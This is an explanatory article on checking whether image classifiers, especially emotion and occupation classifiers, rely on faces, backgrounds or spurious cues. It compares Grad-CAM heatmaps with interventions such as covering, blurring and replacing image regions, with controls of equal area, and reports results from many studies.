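The heatmaps showed that the classifier had learned to use the face and hairstyle to tell doctors from nurses. It also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule based on gender alone would have been right for 85.5% of those images.

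Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of images per label the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. In one example, the first network had mislabeled a doctor as a nurse, with heat on the face and hairstyle, while the retrained network labeled the the image correctly, with heat on the white coat and stethoscope. In another, both networks correctly labeled the image "nurse", so accuracy could not distinguish them, but the heat was on the face for the first network and on the short sleeves for the second.

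The heatmaps alone didn't show that the classifier was using gender, because a face region can also contain a surgical mask or cap. The errors and the gender counts made gender the likely explanation, and the improvement after rebalancing supported it. The classifier probably used other cues too, because a rule based on gender alone would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, well below the classifier's 82%.

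*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) turned the example into a score by counting a Grad-CAM heatmap as biased if it focuses on the face or head, and as unbiased if it focuses on clothing or a stethoscope. According to the paper, imperfect heatmaps can lead to a large overestimate of bias in an unbiased model.

Heat on the face raised suspicion for "nurse" because the face is not an expected region for that label, but the same heat would pass the test for "happy", where the face is the expected region. A classifier that had learned to associate women with happiness from unbalanced photographs could produce the same heatmaps as the first network, and a researcher would find them reassuring.

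### Smaller regions within the face

One remedy is to predict which parts of the face should have high Grad-CAM scores. Psychologists describe expressions with action units, which are numbered movements of one or more facial muscles. Happiness, for example, combines action unit 6, which raises the cheeks, with action unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips.

Tautkutė and Trzciński (2018), in *Classifying and Visualizing Emotions with Emotional DAN*, trained a network, EmotionalDAN, to recognise emotions and locate 68 landmarks on the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth at the same time. For each emotion, they averaged the Grad-CAM heatmaps of front-facing test photographs and listed the landmarks related to the emotion's action units. If the list had n landmarks, they took the n landmarks with the most heat and measured how many were on the list.

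The table shows the overlap for the last two convolutional layers, 4a and 4b. The "random choice" column shows the overlap expected from picking landmarks at random, which is the number of listed landmarks divided by 68.

| Emotion | Listed landmarks | Random choice (%) | Overlap, layer 4a (%) | Overlap, layer 4b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 12 | 17.6 | 37.5 | 31.2 |
| Sadness | 18 | 26.5 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
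| Surprise | 29 | 42.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Fear | 33 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Disgust | 20 | 29.4 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| Anger | 36 | 52.9 | 64.7 | 55.9 |
| Average | – | 36.3 | 47.4 | 46.4 |

The random figures are approximate because the published scores don't quite fit the published lists. For example, an overlap of 37.5% is impossible with 12 landmarks. Even so, comparing the overlaps with chance changes how the results look. Anger has the highest overlap in layer 4a, but its list covers more than half of all the landmarks, so a random choice would do nearly as well. Happiness has one of the lowest overlaps, but that overlap is about twice the chance level. Disgust is below chance in one layer and above it in the next.

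Tautkutė and Trzciński conclude that the network correctly identified the important regions, although they never specified what defines each emotion. However, they also trained it to find facial landmarks, and this task shares convolutional layers with emotion recognition. Heat near the eyes and mouth may therefore partly reflect features the network learned for locating landmarks.

Averaging also hides differences between photographs. In *Interpreting Emotions Through the Grad-CAM Lens*, Gebele, Brune and colleagues (2024) examined convolutional networks trained on three collections of faces, including RAF-DB. They found that the learned features varied within one emotion and did not necessarily match what experts in emotion psychology would expect. Some of the mismatch could come from their method, Guided Grad-CAM, which fails the randomisation test.

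Using a landmark list also means assuming that everyone with a given label makes the same movements. De Carolis, Loglisci and colleagues instead measure the strength of each action unit in the photograph and combine it with the heat around the matching landmarks. This can show that the heat is on a mouth with raised corners, but the classifier could still be responding to lipstick. Heat beside the eyes is ambiguous too, because both raised cheeks and age wrinkle the skin there. Smaller regions rule out more wrong explanations, but even the smallest contain more than expression.

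### Training the heatmap to agree

Researchers can also build the expected regions into the training. Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, used each training photograph's emotion label and landmarks to draw a map, A, of where the relevant action units should appear. They also averaged all the feature maps of a late layer into one grid, T, which they call the layer's attention. The network then learned to minimise

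−log p + λ(1 − cos(T, A))

Here p is the probability of the correct label, and λ sets how much agreement between the maps counts. The cosine similarity, cos(T, A), multiplies the two maps cell by cell, adds up the products and divides by the size of each map. For non-negative maps, it ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern).

The table compares ordinary training with training for agreement. APViT is a transformer that selects image patches using its own attention, so its match is measured on the layer's attention instead of a Grad-CAM heatmap.

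| Test | Match, ordinary | Match, trained to agree | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, trained to agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, RAF-DB | 0.55 | 0.74 | 88.39 | 88.85 |
| Grad-CAM, AffectNet | 0.53 | 0.75 | 60.77 | 62.08 |
| APViT, RAF-DB | 0.38 | 0.85 | 91.00 | 91.03 |
| APViT, AffectNet | 0.45 | 0.84 | 60.62 | 62.28 |

The ordinary scores are less impressive than they look, because a completely flat heatmap would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the expected areas covered a quarter of the image evenly. Training for agreement greatly improved the match in all four cases. On RAF-DB, APViT's match more than doubled, while its accuracy rose by the equivalent of one of the 3,068 test photographs.

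Belharbi and colleagues infer that the network learned different features that served both goals. That may be right, and the larger gains on AffectNet suggest that the networks learned something useful from the extra training. But the map could also have changed more than the decision did. Suppose a classifier's score comes entirely from a detector with a value of 2 over the hair. Training could add a second detector with a value of 10 over the mouth and give it no weight in the score. The average of the two maps would be 5 over the mouth and 1 over the hair, although the score would still depend only on the hair.

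Grad-CAM would expose that trick, because the second detector's channel weight would be zero, but it is vulnerable to others. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) describes networks trained so that their class activation maps highlight the edges of the image, with no loss of performance. In its chest X-ray and synthetic-face examples, the map for the true label missed the target region or covered only its edge. If training can shift the heat to an irrelevant region without affecting accuracy, it may also be able to shift it to the right one without changing what the classifier relies on.

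Agreement with a map is less informative when training rewards it directly, because a high match then mainly shows that the training worked. The Equalizer captioning model from "Women also Snowboard" is a better case. Its training penalised the model's answers, so the heatmaps remained a separate check. A model trained to match a map needs a check outside the training target, such as covering the mouth and seeing whether the answer changes.

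### Planting a cue to see whether heatmaps find it

Nobody knows for certain which features a classifier uses in ordinary photographs. Researchers can get around this by adding an artificial cue to the training images for one label and confirming that the network has learned it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background as the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the answers to the associated label. For the comparison networks, the cue could switch no more than 10%.

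They tested four methods that trace gradients back to the pixels, but not Grad-CAM. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, measured by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
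| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag both when the network used it and when it didn't, and for dogs the two cases were almost indistinguishable. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on the tag, but not proof that it does.

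None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Blur has a location, but it is a quality of the whole background rather than an object in it, just as gender and age are qualities of a whole face.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. For networks that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a label depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, so someone must already suspect the cue.

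A heatmap also can't mark a cue that is missing from the photograph. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images for a task that involved recognising sheep. When the network misclassified a test image without the patch, methods that analyse only the test image could not highlight the cue. The paper's method searches the training images for the responsible pixels, and it gave the patch more importance as the network relied on it more.

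*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's dependence on a spurious cue, but in forms that people often can't perceive. Automated comparisons might therefore detect this dependence even when someone judging heatmaps by eye can't.

### Grad-CAM on altered X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) included Grad-CAM in a similar test in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three cues to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The cues were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted shape that hid part of the lower image. The test images had the same cues in the same proportions, so the networks seemed to improve as they relied more on the cue, and their scores were almost perfect at 100%.

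The researchers chose images where adding the cue changed the network's answer, so they knew the cue mattered. They then measured how much of the cue fell within the 10% of pixels with the highest heatmap values, and how much the heatmap changed when they added the cue.

Both gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, performed poorly. SHAP, which estimates the effect of hiding parts of the image, found the tag very well but did poorly on the bright lines. In the examples, only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way that people could interpret. Attri-Net is a classifier designed to base its answers on its own maps, so it can't explain an existing network. Grad-CAM may have done poorly partly because a thin line is much narrower than one cell of its coarse grid.

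A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), includes an explanation that shows the feature itself. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with enlarged hearts, and the text was legible in the overall picture of the features the model used to detect that condition. It also appeared faintly in the picture for edema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had added it only for enlarged hearts. The two conditions often occur together, so the model had learned the same shortcut for both.

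*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a network's features one at a time. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the network's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The test case is a classifier for collapsed lungs whose positive training images all contain a chest drain. For each feature, an AI auditor sees a row of X-rays marked where that feature responds most strongly, and rates how spurious the marked structure is from 0 to 10. The overlay still shows only where the feature responds, but seeing it across several images makes it easier to tell what the marked regions have in common. On faces, this could distinguish a smile detector from a lipstick detector if the network represents the two separately.

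### Cues that have a place of their own

Heatmaps are more useful when the spurious cue is a separate object. *Intrinsic Bias Identification on Medical Image Datasets* (2022) used class activation maps to show that two networks focused on a white vertical line at the edge of some medical images. After the researchers removed the biased examples linked to the line, a new network almost ignored it, but its map highlighted a white dot at the bottom, another shortcut that the correction had missed.

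A watermark, a chest drain or a ball held beside a smiling person is equally easy to recognise in a heatmap, because it lies outside the expected region and should not count as evidence for the label. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that researchers used a related explanation method and found that CLIP overemphasises text and faces in images. The text also occupied a separate region of the image.

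Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a visible cue to use images that contain the cue and to compute the heatmap for the label associated with it. For a region test, this means including photographs of happy people with balls or watermarks as well as plain portraits. The false alarms in their study are a reason to follow up any hit with a direct test. The region test works much less well for lipstick, skin tone or jaw shape, because these appear on the face, where the heat ought to be.

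### Separating expression from identity

To separate features that share a region, researchers can hold one of them constant. Photographs of the same person with different expressions have the same gender, skin tone and age, so a difference in class score must come from the expression or from incidental changes such as lighting and pose. Photographs of different people with the same expression show the effect of identity. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "happy":

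| | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 | 3 |
| Man | 3 | 1 |

A smile adds 2 to the score, and so does being a woman, so a woman with a neutral expression scores as high as a smiling man. If the classifier used only expression, the rows for men and women would be the same, and if it used only gender, the columns for smiling and neutral faces would be the same. The heat in all four heatmaps could be entirely on the face, in which case the region test would not reveal a problem.

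Suitable photographs already exist. Tautkutė and Trzciński tested EmotionalDAN on JAFFE, which has 213 photographs of 10 Japanese women posing seven expressions. A classifier that relied only on identity would give the same answer for every photograph of a woman and be right for about one photograph in seven, or 14%. EmotionalDAN was right for 46.5%, so it must have used expression to some extent. JAFFE includes only Japanese women, so it can't be used to test whether the network treats other groups differently. CK+ is more varied, with 123 people, and EmotionalDAN's accuracy on it was 73.6%.

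Comparing groups requires careful matching. In the Cambridge study, for example, LLaVA-NeXT's higher success rate for happy women may only reflect broader smiles. Measuring the action units and comparing women and men with equally strong smiles would remove much of that difference. Matching on the annotators' labels alone would work less well, since annotators may need less of a smile to call a woman happy. The software that measures the action units could also be biased, so people should check a sample from each group.

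Matching is simpler when the face should provide no evidence. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on healthcare jobs using a demographically balanced collection of faces. A face doesn't show whether someone is a surgeon or a speech therapist, so if a model consistently links one group with one job, it is stereotyping by appearance. The comparison reveals this without a heatmap, and would do so even if every heatmap were centred on the face.

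## Checking the result by changing the image

In an intervention, researchers change one region of the photograph, run the classifier again and measure how much the class score changes. This tests the classifier without relying on a heatmap. If the score for "happy" stays the same after they replace a smile with a neutral mouth, the classifier did not need the smile in that photograph, even if the heatmap highlights the mouth.

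Grad-CAM's gradients describe how very small changes to the feature maps affect the class score, so they can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole face. Removing the face from the image and running the classifier again measures that effect directly. However, every edit adds new pixels, which can also change the score.

### Covering or blurring a region

The simplest edit is to paint a region one colour, such as grey. The fall in the classifier's score measures how much it relies on that region when the rest of the photograph is intact. But few training photographs contain grey rectangles, so the score may fall just because the edited image is unusual. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

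Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 misclassified the image whether they covered the most relevant patches, the least relevant or a random selection. It predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the worm. Across many photographs, once they had covered a quarter of each image, most of the network's new predictions had little to do with the original subject.

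The bias can also favour one label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. If an emotion classifier defaults to "neutral" in the same way, covering any region will lower the score for "happy" and make that region seem important.

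With a vision transformer, researchers can leave patches out of the input instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues tested a small transformer this way, and its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar examples. Researchers have to remove the patches before the first layer, because after that other patches may contain information about the face.

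A test that removes a region patch by patch needs a rule for which patches on the border to include. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a 24 × 24 grid and removes every patch that touches the object, then repeats the test with a wider and a narrower set of patches. For a face, this would show whether the result depends on the hair around its edge.

A convolutional network can't skip covered pixels, but training it on partly covered images makes it less sensitive to the covering. Jain and colleagues found that this helped a ResNet considerably. The test then applies to the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

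Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output without changing the network. They replace the list of class scores, z, with Wz + b, and choose W and b so that the corrected output for a covered image matches the network's output for the intact one. They fit the correction on images with randomly chosen patches covered. This matters for a region test because a correction fitted only on images with covered faces could learn to restore the answer "happy" even if the network relied on the face, which would hide the effect the test should measure.

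A blurred region looks less strange than a solid block, but blurring removes less information. A lightly blurred smile may still be recognisable, and even a strong blur leaves the skin colour and the position of the head.

### What the outline gives away

A mask that follows a tennis player's outline hides every pixel of the player but can still show that someone is serving. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much such outlines reveal, using photographs of nine broad classes of object, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. When they blacked out each object along its outline, a ResNet-50 still named the correct class 55.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When they blacked out a rectangle around the object instead, accuracy fell to 34.0%, partly because the rectangle also hid some background.

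Even a black rectangle can help a network classify an image. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored 23.6% on the images with a black rectangle. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the rectangle's size, which is related to the kind of object.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) isolates the effect by training a network on masks made from heatmaps, without any pixels from the photographs. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the masked photographs did. In a test of "sports", a rectangle with a generous margin is therefore a safer cover for the body than an exact outline.

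Covering a person doesn't remove every sign of gender from an image. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) describes classifiers trained to predict gender from photographs in which a rectangle hid the person. On one large collection, they scored 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. So if covering the hair leaves the score for "happy" unchanged, the classifier could still be using gender.

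### Controls of equal area

Researchers need a control edit to separate the effect of removing evidence from the effect of damaging the image. The control should do the same damage but leave the evidence in place. If the test covers a face, the control could cover part of a wall with a patch of the same size, shape and colour. Suppose covering the face lowers the probability of "happy" from 0.90 to 0.60, and covering the wall lowers it from 0.90 to 0.65. Only 0.05 of the 0.30 fall is specific to the face.

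A control patch should match the region's shape as well as its size, because the shape of the covered area can also affect accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that covering random cells sometimes hurt accuracy severely on a 56 × 56 grid, more than on a 16 × 16 grid, probably because many small holes make an image look stranger than a few large ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing a heatmap, which adds no information about the model, usually improved the heatmap's result in a removal test, even though the test included a correction for the effects of masks.

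Other edits need similar controls. Researchers who blur the face need to compare the result with that of applying the same blur to an equally large area of wall. If they swap in another person's face, they can make one swap with the same expression as the original and another with a different expression. Both swaps leave a seam and change the person's identity, so the difference between the two results comes mainly from the expression.

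*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds the control into its measure for vision-language models:

reliance = P(wrong answer after a misleading edit) − P(wrong answer after a matched control edit)

To test whether a model relies on the scene, the researchers erase an object by inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, and leave the things that usually appear with it. They then ask the model whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, so the visual damage is identical. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. If editing a region has no more effect than a placebo, the result is no evidence that the model relies on that region.

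Marking an image can make a model less accurate even when the mark hides almost nothing. According to *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), drawing a red circle on the face to direct a model's attention made the model worse at recognising emotions, because the circle made the input unlike the model's training data.

### Models that cannot see the face

Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, covered every face that a detector found in photographs of people in everyday settings. They asked three vision-language models to identify the emotion, first with a simple prompt and then with a longer one that asked for the bodily signs of emotion. The table shows the models' F1 scores, in per cent, on a collection called HECO. F1 is high only if a model finds most examples of a label and is usually right when it gives that label.

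| Model | Simple prompt, face visible | Simple prompt, face covered | Body prompt, face visible | Body prompt, face covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |

With the simple prompt, covering the face cut the scores roughly in half. With the body prompt, Gemini's score fell by only 3 points, so much of the evidence must have been elsewhere in the photographs. The effect of covering a region depends on the prompt as well as the model. The prompts for covered images told the models to ignore the covered area, and there was no control patch of equal size, so the drops in score don't measure only the effect of hiding the face. Covering faces also made "neutral" answers more common, which could reflect missing evidence, missingness bias or both.

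Saim and colleagues also mapped the Llama model's attention weights over the image patches. In intact photographs, the weights in many layers were high on the face, especially the mouth. After the researchers covered the face with a solid block, the weights often stayed high on and around the block. In other cases they fell there but did not rise on the body. High weights on the block don't show that the model was using the facial expression, because the block hid it. These maps show attention rather than Grad-CAM values, but both can be high where there is no useful evidence.

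The models' own descriptions changed much more. On HECO, the share of body-part mentions that referred to the head or face fell from 40.6% to 4.7%, while the share for arms, legs and other limbs rose from 17.1% to 50.2%. This is weak evidence about what the models used, because the prompt told them not to focus on the face.

Medical masks are a more natural way to cover the face. In the study of children described earlier, Kegkeroglou and colleagues found that drawing masks on the faces reduced performance only slightly when the whole body was visible. With the face completely blacked out, the body alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.736, and the masked face alone gave 0.733. Averaging the scores from these two inputs raised the area to 0.764, close to the 0.769 for unmasked faces, so the body and the visible part of the face provided partly different evidence.

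Their networks appear to have been trained on the masked videos, which avoids most of the missingness bias. Training this way also means the results show how well a network can do without seeing the mouth, but not how much a network trained on bare faces depends on the mouth. In their Grad-CAM examples, the heat was on the eyes, foreheads, arms and hands and not on the mask. This fits the scores, but the examples cover only a few frames.

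### Replacing the background

Replacing the background while keeping the person the same measures how much the classifier depends on the setting. The new image contains a complete scene, so it looks more natural than one with a grey background, but cutting out the person leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background.

Xiao and colleagues used two kinds of background swap to separate the effect of the background's class from the effect of editing the image. They put the object on a background from another photograph of the same class or on one from a random class. Their ResNet-50 classified 96.3% of the original photographs correctly, 89.9% after a same-class swap and 75.6% after a random-class swap. Of the total fall of 20.7 percentage points, the same-class swap shows that 6.4 came from the editing or from losing the original scene, which leaves 14.3 for the change of class.

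In a test of "happy", the control would be a background from another photograph with that label. The choice of background matters because, for 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made the network name the background's class. A result from the most misleading background is weak evidence about ordinary ones, so it is better to draw several backgrounds at random.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, kept the background but added random noise to it. Their collection, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 photographs with outlines of the objects. They measured accuracy with noise in the background, a_bg, and with noise in the object, or foreground, a_fg. With ā as the average of the two, they defined

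relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the sensitivity lies between −1 and 1. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70% and the sensitivity is 0.2/(2 × 0.3) = 0.33. A positive value means noise in the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background. Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise in the larger region, but the researchers got similar results when they made the total equal for both regions.

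They also computed Grad-CAM heatmaps and measured their overlap with the objects. The average overlap was similar across models whose sensitivity to the object differed widely. For example, ResNets trained to resist pixel changes designed to mislead them depended much more on backgrounds than ordinary ResNets did. A region test could have given these models similar scores despite this difference.

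Later work varies the background more finely or tests more complicated tasks. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested activity recognition with videos of people doing one activity in front of the setting for another. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) combined cut-out objects with 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairs by how different the object was from the one that belonged there. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, with a drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairs across 35 models. The decline remained after accounting for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges.

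Most backgrounds lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, but some raised it, and the ones that raised it more often showed human environments than nature. The effect of a street or a living room on a "happy" classifier may therefore be hard to predict from experiments with animals in forests.

Bersch and colleagues also found photographs in which many patches in the last layer of a vision transformer pointed to the correct object, but the network gave the wrong answer. A heatmap centred on the object could look reassuring in such a case, even though the evidence in those patches did not decide the result.

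Inpainting can make the edits look smoother, but it can also add unwanted content. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting models because a model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. A model filling in a missing face might similarly draw another smile. Inpainting can also alter pixels outside the edited area. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) compared ordinary inpainted images with versions that had the original pixels restored outside the edit. When the edit covered at most 5% of the image, detectors recognised the ordinary versions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the restored ones. Restoring the original pixels outside the edit is an easy precaution for a region test.

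### Showing one region alone

Covering the face tests whether the classifier needs it, while showing only the face tests whether it is enough. The answers can differ because two regions may contain evidence for the same label. In an invented example, the probability of "happy" is 0.90 for the whole photograph, 0.88 with the face covered, 0.87 with the body covered and 0.20 with both covered. Covering one region at a time suggests that neither matters, although the classifier needs at least one of them. Showing each region alone, or covering both at once, would reveal this.

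Bersch and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of photographs with black, white or random noise and got similar results for all three, which makes it less likely that one odd colour caused the outcome. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than for the original photographs. When shown only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, although they had about 1,000 labels to choose from.

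The test is harder to interpret for people. A face on a plain grey background is unlike most photographs, and enlarging it to fill the image also changes its scale. Keeping the face at its original size and position avoids the change in scale, but a low score could still mean that the classifier has never seen a face without a body. A high score is more informative because it shows that the region was enough even in such an unusual image.

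### Training on one region alone

Training a new classifier on one region removes the mismatch between training and test images. It measures how much information about the label the region contains, but it doesn't show whether the original classifier uses that information. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone named the class of the missing object about 40 to 50% of the time. A network trained on whole photographs could have learned the same background cues or ignored them.

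In *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi (2026) compared three ways of testing how much each part of the body matters, using the same recordings of 97 performers acting out 12 emotions. The recordings are stored as the rotations of 25 joints over time, so there are no pixels or Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers trained small networks on one part of the body at a time. They also took a network trained on the whole body and set the input for one part to zero. In another network, which represents the joints as a connected skeleton, they measured how strongly the score for the correct emotion responded to small changes in each part. The table gives the results in per cent.

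| Part of the body | Accuracy when trained on it alone | Accuracy with it set to zero | Share of gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 17.4 | 8.3 | 47.8 |
| Legs | 19.2 | 9.4 | 22.2 |
| Arms and hands | 20.6 | 9.8 | 13.2 |

The torso had by far the highest gradient saliency but the lowest accuracy on its own, while the arms and hands had the lowest saliency and the highest accuracy. Accuracy with the whole body was 24.9% in the training experiment and 27.1% in the zeroing experiment, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

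Setting any part to zero reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Accuracy was 8.2% when the head was set to zero. Ranking the parts by these figures would be meaningless, because zeros produce impossible poses that the network had never seen. Arzate Cruz and colleagues treat this result only as a diagnostic.

They suggest that the torso acts as a frame of reference. Its movement alone provides little information, but the network may need it to interpret the movement of the limbs. A body in a photograph could similarly help a network interpret the face, for example by showing which way the head is turned. But the saliency figures come from a different network than the accuracy figures, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks.

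### Pasting in an object

Adding an object to an image tests whether that object can cause a label to appear. Doulfoukar and colleagues used this test to follow up on the associations they had found with EmoCAM, their method for identifying which objects EmoNet relied on.

EmoCAM combines an object detector with Grad-CAM and keeps the boxes that pass the 0.3 threshold mentioned earlier. For each emotion label and kind of object, it reports the percentage of images with at least one such box. These percentages give the ranking in which faces and clothing came first.

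This ranking reflects both what the network highlights and what the images contain. Every photograph in the collection shows several people, so faces and clothing have more chances to pass the threshold than footballs do. Dividing each figure by the percentage of images in which the detector found that object would partly correct for this. Small boxes are still a problem, as in the image where an ear outscored the face. Covering the ear and then an equal area of cheek would be a simple check of that result.

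Doulfoukar and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other explanation methods: Ablation-CAM, LIME, LRP and LIFT-CAM. They found strong correlations between the results of every pair of methods and concluded that the choice of method makes little difference. But agreement between methods does not show that they are faithful to the network. All five used the same images, boxes and predicted labels, and the comparison used raw counts of images. Suppose the detector finds faces in 96 of 100 images, clothing in 90 and balls in 4. A method that kept half the boxes at random would count about 48, 45 and 2. Two such methods would rank the categories almost identically without using any information about the network.

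Methods can also share a weakness. LIME, for example, covers parts of the image to see how the classifier's answer changes, so it is vulnerable to missingness bias. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet, filling the covered parts with each of eight colours, and found that the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did.

Pasting a rugby ball into the photograph gives more direct evidence. The table shows EmoNet's probabilities (in per cent) for the photograph with the ball in different places.

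| Position of the ball | Joy | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 92.9 | 1.8 |
| Over one person's head | 30.2 | 66.1 |
| Immediately left of that person's face | 34.2 | 62.1 |
| Immediately right of that person's face | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Over the other person's head | 52.0 | 30.7 |

Predicted excitement rose sharply even when the ball was beside the face, so hiding the face can't be the whole explanation. But the ball's position also affected the result, and the ball always covered some part of the image, so the test can't fully separate the effect of adding the ball from the effect of hiding what was behind it.

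To separate the two effects, Doulfoukar and colleagues pasted a rugby ball, a football or a lotus flower into every photograph at each of 17 positions. Each object was a fifth as tall as the image. When the label changed, the most common new label was "excitement" at 4 positions for the rugby ball, 7 for the football and none for the flower. The flower also changed far fewer labels. It serves as a control because it too covers part of the image and looks out of place. The difference therefore suggests that EmoNet responds to something about the balls. This could be their colour, shape or texture, and testing a plain oval in the same colours would help to distinguish these.

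Several probabilities can change at once, so a single number for the total shift is useful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. In one example, erasing the ducks from a picture changed a model's answer about "children running near ducks" by 0.996. The rugby ball over the head changed EmoNet's answer by at least 0.64.

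### When the heatmap and the intervention disagree

The following example is invented. A classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "happy", and the face has the highest region share, at 40%. Researchers then make these edits, one at a time:

| Edit | Probability of "happy" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Cover the face | 0.85 |
| Cover an equal area of wall | 0.87 |
| Replace the background with one from another happy photograph | 0.84 |
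| Replace the background with one from a photograph that isn't happy | 0.40 |

Covering the face lowers the classifier's score by only 0.02 more than covering the wall does. Swapping in the second background lowers it by 0.44 more than swapping in the first. In this photograph, the classifier's answer depends mainly on the background, even though the face has a high share of the Grad-CAM total.

Probabilities can hide large effects when a classifier is very confident, so researchers should also compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.990 lowers the log-odds by 2.31. With only two labels, the log-odds equal the difference between the two class scores. Covering the face lowers the log-odds by 0.46, and the second background lowers them by 2.60.

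The researchers still can't conclude that the classifier ignores the face, because the original background may have been enough to produce the answer alone. To check, they can cover the face after replacing the background. If the probability then falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the face does contribute, and the first test didn't show this because the original background made up for the missing face. They should also try several replacement backgrounds, since a funeral scene might lower the score by adding evidence for "sad" rather than removing evidence for "happy".

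The next table gives the four possible combinations of share and effect. A share is high if it exceeds a suitable baseline, such as the share from borrowed masks. The effect is what remains after subtracting the effect of the control edit.

| Region share | Effect of changing the region | What to conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The classifier relies on something in the region | Change one feature, such as the smile, and keep the rest of the face |
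| High | Small | The heatmap marks evidence that the answer did not need | Cover other regions too, in case one is compensating; compare with HiResCAM |
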